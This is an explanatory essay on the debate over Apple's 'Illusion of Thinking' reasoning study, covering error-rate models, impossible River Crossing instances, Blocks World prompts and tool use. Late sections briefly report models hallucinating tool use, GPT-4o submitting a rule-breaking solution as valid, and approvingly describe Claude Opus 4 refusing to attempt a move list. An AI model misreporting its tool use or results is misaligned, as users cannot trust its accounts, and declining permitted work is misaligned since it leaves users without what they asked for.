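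A model with a constant error rate can also easily get past move 100 with ten disks and then fail before move 50 with twelve. At an error rate of 1% per move, 39% of lists go wrong within the first 50 moves and 37% survive the first 100, whether the puzzle has ten disks or twelve. It would take a comparison of averages over many answers to show that models do worse on the early moves of a larger puzzle.

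The test at temperature zero addresses a narrower version of the error explanation, in which the model rates the right move as most likely but random sampling occasionally picks a wrong token. DeepSeek-R1's collapse at temperature zero counts against that version. But a model can still make mistakes at temperature zero, because it always writes the token it rates as most likely, even when that token is wrong.

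The test also provides less data than it seems to. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is always the same puzzle, so a model at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer on every run, and its score at each size will be close to either 0% or 100%. Whether it collapses completely or scores perfectly can depend on a single early mistake or a lucky path. It is hard to conclude much from a collapse at eight disks under those conditions, since the same model solved the eight-disk puzzle on some runs with randomness switched on.

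The researchers' strongest argument against accumulated errors as the explanation comes from the other puzzles. At 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would complete an 11-move River Crossing solution 95% of the time, but most models failed it, so those failures need a different explanation.

A constant error rate also fits the results poorly within Tower of Hanoi. In the eight-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at around move 50, which implies that it got about 2% of moves wrong. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but it solved it almost every time. The error rate must therefore have been higher in the larger puzzle. One possible cause is that the model stops working through individual moves above seven disks, which would probably make it more likely to get each move wrong.

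### Errors that share a cause

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another reason why accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. They start from attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token as it produces the next one. In a long list of similar moves, the model has to pick out the few tokens that matter from hundreds that look like them. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that it does this slightly imprecisely, that the imprecision builds up over the length of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The errors at different steps are then correlated, because the same imprecision affects all of them. With some further assumptions, they arrive at a formula for the share of correct answers to a task of length $c$:

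$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function, $r$ measures the noise per token, and $q$ is the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. For $q=4$ the formula simplifies to $a = 1-(1+x)e^{-x}$, with $x = 2/(rc^2)$. The table below compares this formula with a constant error rate, using the number of moves as $c$ and setting both curves to 50% at seven disks.

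| Disks | Constant error rate | Correlated errors, $q=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | over 99% |
| 6 | 71% | 99% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 25% | 7% |
| 9 | 6% | 0.5% |

The value of $q$ is illustrative, not fitted to Apple's data, but the right-hand column looks more like Apple's results, which were almost perfect at five disks, still above half at around 100 moves, and close to zero soon after. Both curves are smooth, and neither has a size at which the model switches from reasoning to something else.

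To test their formula, Raju and Netrapalli gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They report that a constant error rate fits the results badly. Their own formula fits most of them well, although it deviates in some cases and fails completely in one. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

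The fits are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the account of attention behind it. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, and Raju and Netrapalli fit the data about as well when they changed their assumption about how quickly errors build up. Still, the fits show that accuracy can fall steeply on long, repetitive tasks without a separate failure of reasoning at the point where it drops.

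### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because the full answer looks too long, they should do much better when each prompt asks for only a few moves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Each prompt gave the position reached by the model's previous moves and asked for a fixed number of further moves. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. They concluded that the output limit was only part of the problem and that the models also have cognitive limits.

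The result is evidence against the idea that models fail only because of the length of a single answer. The token counts are also evidence against it, because the model used fewer tokens per prompt once the puzzle was too large for it, even though each prompt asked for only a few moves.

If a model still fails when the solution is split across several prompts, accumulated errors could still be the cause, because a wrong move spoils the solution whichever prompt it occurs in. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right will complete a 255-move solution without error 28% of the time, whether it writes the moves in one response or in fifty. Starting partway through may even make the task harder, since the model first has to work out what stage of the solution it has reached.

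Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared Gemini's results with Apple's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated by eye from the published plots. Because both the model and the method changed, the comparison can't show how much the shorter prompts helped or hurt Gemini. Ten trials is also a small sample. A model that solves a puzzle 20% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of failing all ten.

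In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, with a shared memory of earlier moves. The pair did worse than the single model and began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shifted disks back and forth without reaching the goal, while still using many tokens. None of the three explanations accounts for this, because in these trials the models had plenty of room, did not stop early, and made only legal moves. The setup seems a likely cause, since the same model handled four disks better alone, but the failure shows that a model can follow the rules at every step and still lose track of the plan.

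### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) also split the puzzle across many prompts. Their system, MAKER, uses relatively small models without reasoning training, and it solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER differs from the stepwise test in two main ways. Each call to a model asks for a single move, with only the information needed for that move, so the model never has to find its place in a long list. The system also takes several answers for each move and puts them to a vote. It keeps asking until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$, and there is one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

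$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose the model gets 99% of single moves right without a vote. With $k=3$, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a million moves, so the system has only about a one-in-three chance of finishing the twenty-disk puzzle. With $k=4$, a wrong answer wins about once in a hundred million moves, and the chance of finishing rises to 99%.

Voting works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. If a wrong move is its most common answer in some position, more votes make that error more likely. To reduce this risk, MAKER discards responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, on the grounds that the move may be wrong too.

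The contrast with Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supports the accumulated-error explanation. Both groups broke the puzzle into short prompts, but only the group that used voting corrected mistakes along the way, and it reached twenty disks rather than eight. Its success also suggests that the models' mistakes on single moves were mostly random, since voting would not have corrected a systematic preference for a wrong move anywhere in the solution.

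The result shows what a system can do, not what one model can do in one response. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step, and left open how a system could find a good way to divide a task by itself. That division is obvious in Tower of Hanoi, but it is a large part of the work of writing a long program or a proof, where two correct steps may also look so different that a simple vote can't match them. MAKER does rule out the strongest reading of the collapse at eight disks, that language models can't be made to follow a simple procedure for thousands of steps.

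### How the length of a task relates to progress

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many steps a model can carry out when it doesn't have to plan any of them. Each model had a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the model was given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the list of words), any failure had to come from execution.

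In the first experiment, models received one word per turn and answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although knowledge can't have been the reason.

The models also made mistakes more often as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its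 earlier ones. Very large models without reasoning still showed the effect, but Qwen's reasoning models did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning probably doesn't explain Apple's results, because Apple's software stopped counting at the first illegal move, when the model had no earlier illegal moves to imitate. The growing text is a more plausible influence, and Raju and Netrapalli also attribute the failures to it.

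In their last experiment, Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These results don't show how far the models would get in Tower of Hanoi, where each position depends on the one before. In the single-turn task, a model can add up numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, and the researchers acknowledge that the task doesn't have to be done in sequence.

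They argue that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models evidently knew the plan and followed it correctly for many moves. The Apple researchers would not accept the distinction, because they count consistent execution of logical steps as part of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning", but the two views lead to different expectations about improvement. It isn't obvious how to give a model an understanding of a procedure it lacks, but if it understands the procedure and occasionally makes mistakes, anything that makes those mistakes rarer will let it finish longer tasks.

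The second case has a simple formula. With a constant step accuracy $p$ and no self-correction, the length of task that a model completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. The model with 99.9% accuracy can therefore complete tasks five times as long as the one with 99.5%. On a test of single steps, the two would differ by less than half a percentage point, and someone who saw only that result could reasonably conclude that progress had nearly stopped. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which fits the data poorly, so the exact lengths aren't reliable, but very small gains per step can still make a large difference on long tasks.

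Counting disks also hides these gains. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that halves its error rate can solve a puzzle with only one more disk, and a tenfold reduction adds about three. The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 on the running-sum task is roughly twentyfold. If that difference carried over to Tower of Hanoi, a plot of accuracy against disks would show the same sharp drop about four disks later.

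## Impossible instances and short puzzles that models still failed

Models in Apple's study failed River Crossing at 11 moves and Checker Jumping at 24. The length of the answer can't explain these failures, because listing the moves for either puzzle takes only a few hundred tokens and the limit was 64,000. The larger River Crossing puzzles, however, had no solution.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

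Whether N pairs of actors and agents can cross the river depends on k, the number of people the boat holds. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the condition under which everyone can get across:

$$k \ge 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \le 2k-1.$$

Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Three seats are enough for at most five pairs, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible.

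When there are agents on both banks, neither bank can have more actors than agents, because an actor may be with other actors' agents only if their own agent is there too. There are equally many actors and agents in total, so each bank must hold complete pairs. From such a position, a three-seat boat can take one pair over and then bring one pair back, which makes no net progress.

The agents therefore have to cross in two large groups. Some actors go ahead, three agents cross to join their own three actors, and one pair brings the boat back. The agents of the N − 2 pairs now on the near bank all have to leave in a single trip, because if only some went, their actors would be left with other actors' agents. With five pairs, three agents have to leave, and they fit in the three-seat boat, but with six pairs there are four, so the puzzle can't be solved. For a boat with k seats, where k is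 2 or 3, the same argument gives $N-k+1 \le k$, which is the condition above. A four-seat boat avoids this problem because it can take two pairs over and bring one back, which moves one more pair across on each round trip.

Mathematicians knew about the limit long before 2025. Apple's puzzle is the jealous husbands problem, with agents as the husbands and actors as the wives. Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018), which both critiques of Apple's puzzle cite, traces it to a collection by the medieval scholar Alcuin. The limit also appears in the AI literature. *LLM+AL* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, reproduces variants of the related missionaries and cannibals puzzle from a 1998 list by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. In one, the boat holds three, and five of each can cross "but not six". The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has looser rules than Apple's,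 which depend only on how many people of each kind are together, so a crossing that is impossible there is also impossible for actors and agents.

Opus and Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero on these puzzles for correctly recognising that they were unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so. Apple's software removed answers that ignored the requested format, and an answer explaining that nobody can cross would contain no list of moves. The zeros therefore more likely came from models that submitted an illegal crossing. The prompt encouraged this mistake by asking "How should they cross the river?" and requiring a list. No answer could have scored above zero, so these scores can't show how accuracy changes with puzzle size.

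Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from their revised paper without plainly saying that they were impossible. They are right that a four-seat boat would have made the puzzles a poorer test of planning, since a solver who notices the "two pairs over, one pair back" routine can repeat it until everyone is across.

### Three pairs and eleven crossings

Their other argument is stronger. Most of the models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. *On Illusion of Thinking*, msukhareva's blog post defending Apple's paper, calls River Crossing the paper's biggest weakness but makes the same point about three pairs.

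In a shortest solution for three pairs, the first four crossings leave two actors on the far bank and the boat on the near one. Two agents then join them, an actor and their agent return, and two agents cross. Four more crossings bring over the remaining actors. The sixth crossing is probably the hardest to find, because it takes back a pair that has already reached the far bank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first illegal move before this step, as early as move 4.

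A solver in River Crossing always has a legal move, because the people who just crossed can go back. A bad plan may lead it to repeat moves but never forces an illegal one. To check whether a crossing is legal, the solver only has to look at who is on each bank and in the boat. The early errors are therefore evidence that the model checked the rules badly, whatever its ability to plan. Shojaee and colleagues similarly conclude that current models may have limited ability to verify and satisfy constraints while planning.

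Their suggestion that puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web is harder to accept. The jealous husbands problem usually has three couples and a two-seat boat, which is the same puzzle these models failed. The models may not have recognised it with actors and agents in place of couples, or their training data may have often contained the puzzle but rarely a full solution. The first possibility would be easy to test by giving a model the puzzle in both wordings.

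### A hundred pairs can be easier than five

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and making ten attempts at each. They kept Apple's prompts with minor changes. Gemini easily solved the puzzles with a two-seat boat and reliably solved one with a hundred pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, and did worst with five. It used the most tokens on these two puzzles, so it did not fail just because it stopped early.

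The shortest solutions for up to five pairs follow from the argument about complete pairs. For a hundred pairs, the table gives the length of the simple routine:

| Pairs | Seats in the boat | Crossings | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | solved easily |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | solved easily |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | struggled |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | did worst |
| 6 or more | 3 | no solution | not tested |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | solved reliably |

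These puzzles don't always get harder as the number of pairs or crossings grows. Three pairs and five pairs both take 11 crossings, yet one puzzle was easy for Gemini and the other very hard. The hundred-pair puzzle takes about eighteen times as many crossings, but these all follow one routine, and the model only has to keep track of which pair comes next.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty of five pairs to a shortage of valid solutions. This fits the argument above, because five pairs can cross the river in a three-seat boat only if three agents cross, a pair returns and three agents cross again. Four pairs are less constrained, since the agents can cross in groups of two and three in either order. But three pairs in a two-seat boat are as tightly constrained as five in a three-seat boat, and Gemini solved that version easily. The most likely difference is familiarity,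 since three couples and a two-seat boat is the version most people know.

The paper's discussion describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat as having more room for solutions, but by the paper's own condition they have none. The abstract also refers to "over 100 agent pairs", although the largest puzzle reported has exactly 100.

Apple's plot of River Crossing accuracy against size has a related problem. The boat grows from two seats to three between three and four pairs, so the four-pair puzzle has a shorter solution than the three-pair one. Shojaee and colleagues describe the number of moves as growing almost in proportion to the number of pairs, but puzzles with two, three, four and five pairs take 5, 11, 9 and 11 moves. In their revised paper, they write that they use complexity mostly to follow a model within one puzzle, not to compare different puzzles. That is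 reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the rules stay the same as disks are added, but less so for River Crossing, where the boat's capacity also changes.

The new results don't overturn Apple's finding for three pairs. That puzzle was solvable in both studies, so leaving out impossible puzzles cannot explain why Gemini solved it when most of Apple's models did not. Gemini was a different model, and the small changes to the prompt may have helped. Its success shows that not all reasoning models of 2025 failed this puzzle, which weakens the case for a barrier in the way such models are trained. But its trouble with four and five pairs shows that a strong model could still fail a puzzle that takes only 9 or 11 moves to solve.

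### Checker Jumping

Checker Jumping is solvable at every size, and the rules stay the same. Models' accuracy collapsed at four checkers a side, where every solution takes 24 moves. If occasional slips were the only cause, a model would have to get about one move in eight wrong for its success rate to fall to 5%.

Only one square is empty, so at most four checkers can move at any time: one from each neighbouring square and one from each square beyond. The puzzle is difficult because most wrong choices can't be undone. With two checkers a side, the starting position is RR_BB. If a red checker slides forward and the other red one slides up behind it, the position becomes _RRBB and nobody can move. An illegal move at that point would be the model's second mistake, after the slide that left it stuck. How far a model gets before its first illegal move is therefore less informative here than in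 River Crossing, where a legal move always exists.

Only one sequence of moves works, apart from the choice of which colour starts, and it follows a regular pattern. With four checkers a side, red makes one move, blue two, red three, blue four, red four, blue four, red three, blue two and red one, for a total of 24. A person who knows the pattern can write out the solution with almost no searching, much as in Tower of Hanoi.

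Shojaee and colleagues gave models a worked example with one checker a side, which takes three moves and is too short to reveal this pattern. A model that had not learned the pattern in training had to discover it or search move by move, keeping track of the board. The failure at 24 moves is good evidence that these models could not do this reliably, but it doesn't show which part was hard for them.

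### What the supplied algorithms could show

Giving models a procedure made no meaningful difference in either Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and Apple's researchers concluded that models are bad at carrying out steps. Critics objected that models already knew the Tower of Hanoi procedure. This objection mainly makes the result less surprising, since it explains why supplying the procedure didn't help. Much of the researchers' conclusion still holds, because a model that knows the right procedure and still produces a wrong list of moves has failed to carry it out, whether it made a mistake or stopped working through the moves.

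The form of the procedure matters too. Apple's version is recursive: it solves a puzzle by calling itself on smaller ones. For eight disks this takes 255 calls, nested up to eight deep, and a model working through them has to keep track of which are unfinished. A simpler rule alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. To follow this rule, a model needs only the current position and which kind of move comes next. If models did much better with it, their trouble would lie in keeping track of nested calls. Apple's experiment cannot distinguish that from a general weakness at following instructions.

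Shojaee and colleagues added the Checker Jumping version to answer the objection about familiarity. They argue that if being given the method didn't help models in Tower of Hanoi only because they already knew it, it should have clearly helped them in a less familiar puzzle. They say the new task only requires models to execute a solution, not discover one.

But the procedure they supplied is a backtracking search, which tries the legal moves from left to right and backs up at dead ends. With two checkers a side, a solver following it makes 14 moves to find the 8-move solution, because 6 lead nowhere and must be undone. The number of dead ends grows with the puzzle. A model following the procedure must also keep an accurate record of the positions it has backed out of.

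The instructions are also incomplete. The main procedure in the printed pseudocode calls a second one, TryMove, for each possible move, but the pseudocode never defines TryMove or uses its result, and the main procedure ends by returning "no solution found". An accompanying note to use backtracking and check moves with TryMove makes the intention clear enough, but the model still has to supply the step that makes the search work.

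The lack of improvement in Checker Jumping would be expected even from a model that follows instructions well, because "try moves and back up when stuck" is little more than a description of solving the puzzle. A fairer test would give the model the pattern of one red move, two blue moves and so on. If a model still failed at 24 moves with that pattern in its prompt, the result would support Shojaee and colleagues' claim about execution much more directly.

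### Blocks World and the word "minimum"

Accuracy on Blocks World collapsed much later, at about 30 blocks. Solutions at that size are still short. At ten tokens a move, even a list of 100 moves would take only about 1,000 tokens. A model could write out the full arrangement of blocks after every move and stay well within its token limit.

DeepSeek-R1 also failed on small puzzles. It solved 44.1% of those with four blocks, where B starts on A, D starts on C, and the goal is a stack of D, B, C and A from the bottom up. The shortest solution has seven moves. The solver puts B on D, A in the empty space and B on A, and then moves D, B, C and A to the first space in turn. This is slightly awkward because B has to move twice before D is free. The puzzle is small enough for a person to solve with four coins, so a shortage of tokens is not a plausible cause of the failures.

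Opus and Lawsen offer another reason for the failures in Blocks World. They quote the phrase "the minimum sequence of moves" from Apple's prompt, although the simulator accepted any legal solution. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large puzzle, but finding a nearly shortest one is easy. A model that took the prompt literally might have wasted effort on a harder problem than the one Apple was scoring.

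The June version of Apple's paper supports the quotation, because it describes the objective of Blocks World as finding "the minimum number of moves". In the revised paper, the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping contain only a request for "the sequence of moves". Yet the printed prompts may not match what the models received. In the Tower of Hanoi trace that Shojaee and colleagues reprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts to question a correct three-move answer, writing that the problem had mentioned "find the minimum sequence of moves". Either the model misquoted its prompt, or the prompt in that run included the word "minimum" and the printed one does not.

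The wording is flawed, but the argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it looks. The hardness result describes how the work grows across all possible arrangements of blocks, so it doesn't show that one puzzle with four blocks and seven moves is hard. It also comes from the standard version of Blocks World, where the table always has room for another block. A solver can easily find a nearly shortest solution there by spreading all the blocks out on the table and building the goal from the bottom up. Apple's puzzle has room for only three stacks, so this method isn't available.

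The same difference affects Opus and Lawsen's comparison of Blocks World with Tower of Hanoi. They estimate that the number of choices at each step of Blocks World is roughly the square of the number of blocks. Apple's version has far fewer, never more than six, because it has three stacks and the solver moves one of three top blocks to one of two other places. They are still right that a short solution can be harder to find than a long one.

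Asking for the shortest solution could still have hurt accuracy if it led models to abandon a valid solution and look for a shorter one. Opus and Lawsen did not test this, which would have required running the same puzzles with and without the word "minimum" and comparing the scores.

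## Whether solving a puzzle by writing a program counts as reasoning

In Opus and Lawsen's one new experiment, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. The full list of moves would be far too long for one response. Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, and conclude that the models reason well when they don't have to write out every move.

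Apple's researchers reject that conclusion, because they don't think a model that gets a program to solve a puzzle has necessarily reasoned about it.

### What the Lua test shows

A correct function can be very short:

```lua
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("Move disk " .. n .. " from " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
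end

hanoi(15, "A", "C", "B")
```

The number of disks appears only in the program's last line, so writing the program for 15 disks is no harder than writing it for three. A model that can write it will succeed at every size. The test therefore can't show the puzzle size at which a model begins to fail, which is what Apple's experiment measured.

The evidence is also thin. Opus and Lawsen give no success rates or number of trials, and they admit in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical sample. They say they tested the same models as Apple, but only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study.

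The models had almost certainly seen this program in training. Lawsen's prompt didn't state the rules, so a model had to know the puzzle and could have recalled the function without working anything out. A harder test would change a rule, for example by forbidding moves directly between the first and third pegs. The standard program would then print illegal moves, and the model would have to adapt it.

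Still, a model that can write this function can produce the procedure, so it can't be failing to list the moves because it lacks the method.

### Apple's case against tools

Shojaee and colleagues explain in their revised paper that they did not let models run code because they wanted to find out whether models can understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps. If a model recalls a standard program and a computer runs it, the answer is correct even if the model did none of these things. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and is testing what the student understands.

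Apple's researchers also cite the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to choose which characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside think he understands Chinese, although he doesn't. The researchers argue that a model could likewise use a tool effectively without understanding the problem.

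Their last argument is that, in practice, a model has to choose its tools, give them the right inputs and use the results in later steps. They doubt that a model can write complex code or coordinate several tools on a harder problem if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of simple steps.

The exam comparison is a good defence of the study's design, because an exam that forbids calculators still measures something. The Chinese room fits less well. The man in the room follows written rules step by step, which is what Apple asked the models to do when it put the procedure in the prompt. If following rules is no evidence of understanding, neither is a flawless list of 255 moves. The person who wrote the rulebook had to know Chinese, and a model that works out a program for itself, rather than copying it from memory, is more like that person.

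Apple's researchers write that tool use becomes valuable when nobody has a program for the problem and developing one takes reasoning. Both sides could therefore accept a test in which a model writes a program for an unfamiliar puzzle, but Tower of Hanoi is too well known for that.

### Should a general intelligence need a script?

Other critics of Apple's paper argued that choosing to write a program is itself intelligent, because part of intelligence is recognising when a computer would do a job better. Hardly anyone could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and a sensible programmer would write a script instead. These critics also asked why anyone should judge a language model separately from the system around it, when products such as ChatGPT already included a code interpreter.

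Lawsen's test doesn't measure this kind of judgement, because the prompt told the models to write a program. Better evidence comes from the rerun of Apple's puzzles in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the algorithm unprompted but then also submitted a wrong list of moves. A person who recognised that the job needed a computer would have left the list out or warned that it was unreliable. Claude Opus 4 came closer, since it often refused to attempt the list.

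Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, acknowledges that people have similar limits but doesn't accept this as an excuse. He thinks an artificial general intelligence should be able to do what simple software does, including multiplying long numbers and solving Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. His argument has some merit. People are slow and unreliable at long calculations, which is partly why they built computers, so human error is an odd standard for judging a machine.

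Whether AI meets Marcus's standard depends on what counts as the AI. The models in Apple's study did not meet it on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi when they had to write out the moves. A model with a code interpreter can meet it by writing and running a simple program. Marcus's argument is therefore a good reason not to call those language models general intelligences by themselves, but it has little bearing on a system that combines a model with ordinary software.

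### River Crossing with a code interpreter

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer employees writing in a personal capacity, compared models with and without tools in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They call the difference an "agentic gap". They argue that the models can reason, but that a text-only test gives them no way to act on their reasoning.

Without tools, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini failed every nontrivial River Crossing puzzle it was given, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Several times it answered that a solvable puzzle was logically impossible. With Python, o4-mini and GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, solved puzzles up to that size. They usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that finds every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until everyone is across. With five pairs, the ten people and the boat can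 each be on either bank, so there are at most $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ positions, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

Khan and colleagues then tried 20 pairs with a four-seat boat, where the same count gives about two trillion positions. GPT-4o rejected a full search as infeasible and instead ran a plausible routine in Python that broke the rules. It submitted the invalid solution without detecting the mistake. The first plan o4-mini tried was also wrong, but it simulated the crossings, found the failure and switched to a routine that moves people in pairs. It tested this routine before giving a correct answer.

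This is a good example of a model using a tool to check its own plan, which it would not need to do if it were recalling a program. But the evidence is three ChatGPT conversations, and Khan and colleagues report no success rates. Another attempt might have reversed the contrast between GPT-4o and o4-mini.

They also present the 20-pair puzzle as far more complex than those on which models collapsed. But with a four-seat boat, a simple back-and-forth routine solves it in 37 crossings. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved the puzzle with 100 pairs without a program.

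The five-pair puzzle is better evidence of what tools add, since it is hard to solve by hand. The computer searched for the solution, but o4-mini had to translate the rule about actors and agents into code correctly. It could evidently state the rule precisely, even though it failed to find a valid crossing when it worked in text.

### All four puzzles with Python

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a larger experiment with all four of Apple's puzzles. They tested DeepSeek-V3 against DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with its thinking mode off and on. Each model made five attempts at each of six puzzle sizes, from 3 to 13. When models had to list the moves directly, none solved any puzzle of size nine or above. When they wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it, they succeeded this often at every size:

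| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| River Crossing | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Blocks World | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The scores don't change with size, which is what one would expect if each program worked either for every size or for none. The thirty attempts behind each entry may therefore amount to only about five independent ones.

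Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models with tools consistently outperform standard models with the same tools. Their results support this for only two of the four puzzles, because every model was perfect on Tower of Hanoi and none solved Checker Jumping.

For River Crossing, Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, but they also report that DeepSeek-R1 solved puzzles with 7 to 13 pairs, which can't be solved with a three-seat boat. Either the boat was larger than they describe or their software accepted illegal crossings.

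The uniform failure on Checker Jumping is suspicious too. With three checkers a side, the board has only 140 possible arrangements, so a simple search should find the solution. Song and colleagues take the result as a sign that models still can't solve some hard reasoning tasks, even with tools. A fault in the prompt or scoring could also explain why every program failed.

The Blocks World result is more convincing. At each size, the two reasoning models succeeded in all ten attempts and the two standard models in three of ten, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The output limit can't explain the gain from Python here, because the solutions are short. The programs must have helped by doing the search, and the reasoning models were better at writing them.

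Song and colleagues also tried a condition in which each model wrote pseudocode and then worked through it in text, without an interpreter. None of the four models solved Tower of Hanoi with nine or more disks this way, although all of them wrote Python programs that solved it with thirteen. The two conditions used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out. The models knew how to solve the puzzle, as critics had argued, but Apple's researchers were right that they couldn't reliably execute the solution.

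In another condition, models could spread an answer over up to five responses and carry notes from one to the next. None of them got past seven disks this way either.

### Whether better reasoning makes tool use more reliable

The Tower of Hanoi results are also relevant to Apple's practical argument. With thinking mode off, Qwen 3 solved the five-disk puzzle in only one of five attempts when it listed the moves, but every program it wrote for the puzzle worked. A model can therefore be poor at carrying out steps and still write a correct program, at least when the program is short and familiar.

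More complicated tool use is less reassuring. *The Reasoning Trap* reports tests in which models had either no tools or only irrelevant ones. As reinforcement learning improved the models' reasoning, they became more likely to hallucinate tool use in these tests, even when the training consisted of tasks without tools, such as mathematics. Apple's researchers therefore have reason to worry about reliability, but the same result makes their assumption that good tool use depends on the same ability as good reasoning look doubtful.

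*From Proof to Program* (2025) also provides evidence for their distinction between a correct answer and good reasoning. Access to a code interpreter raised the models' final-answer scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but their reasoning became shallower. The more often they called the tool, the less coherent their reasoning was.

### What a network can do and what a system can do

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the argument may ultimately be a philosophical one about what constitutes reasoning, and part of it is. But however one defines reasoning, what a neural network can do by writing text alone is a factual question, and what a deployed system can do when the network can also run code and check the results is a separate one. Apple tested networks, while Khan and Song and their colleagues also tested systems. A system's success on a puzzle doesn't show that the network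 could have solved it by writing text alone.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models with and without tools on puzzles that require a sequence of operations to turn one arrangement of items into another. Accuracy was 76–94% with tools and 17–42% without. Unaided accuracy fell below half between 19 and 31 steps. GPT-4o's unaided accuracy was 78% at ten steps and 34% at thirty.

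They account for the decline with an error rate that grows as the reasoning gets longer. If the chance of an error at step $d$ is $\epsilon_0 + cd$, the chance of completing $m$ steps without one is at most

$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

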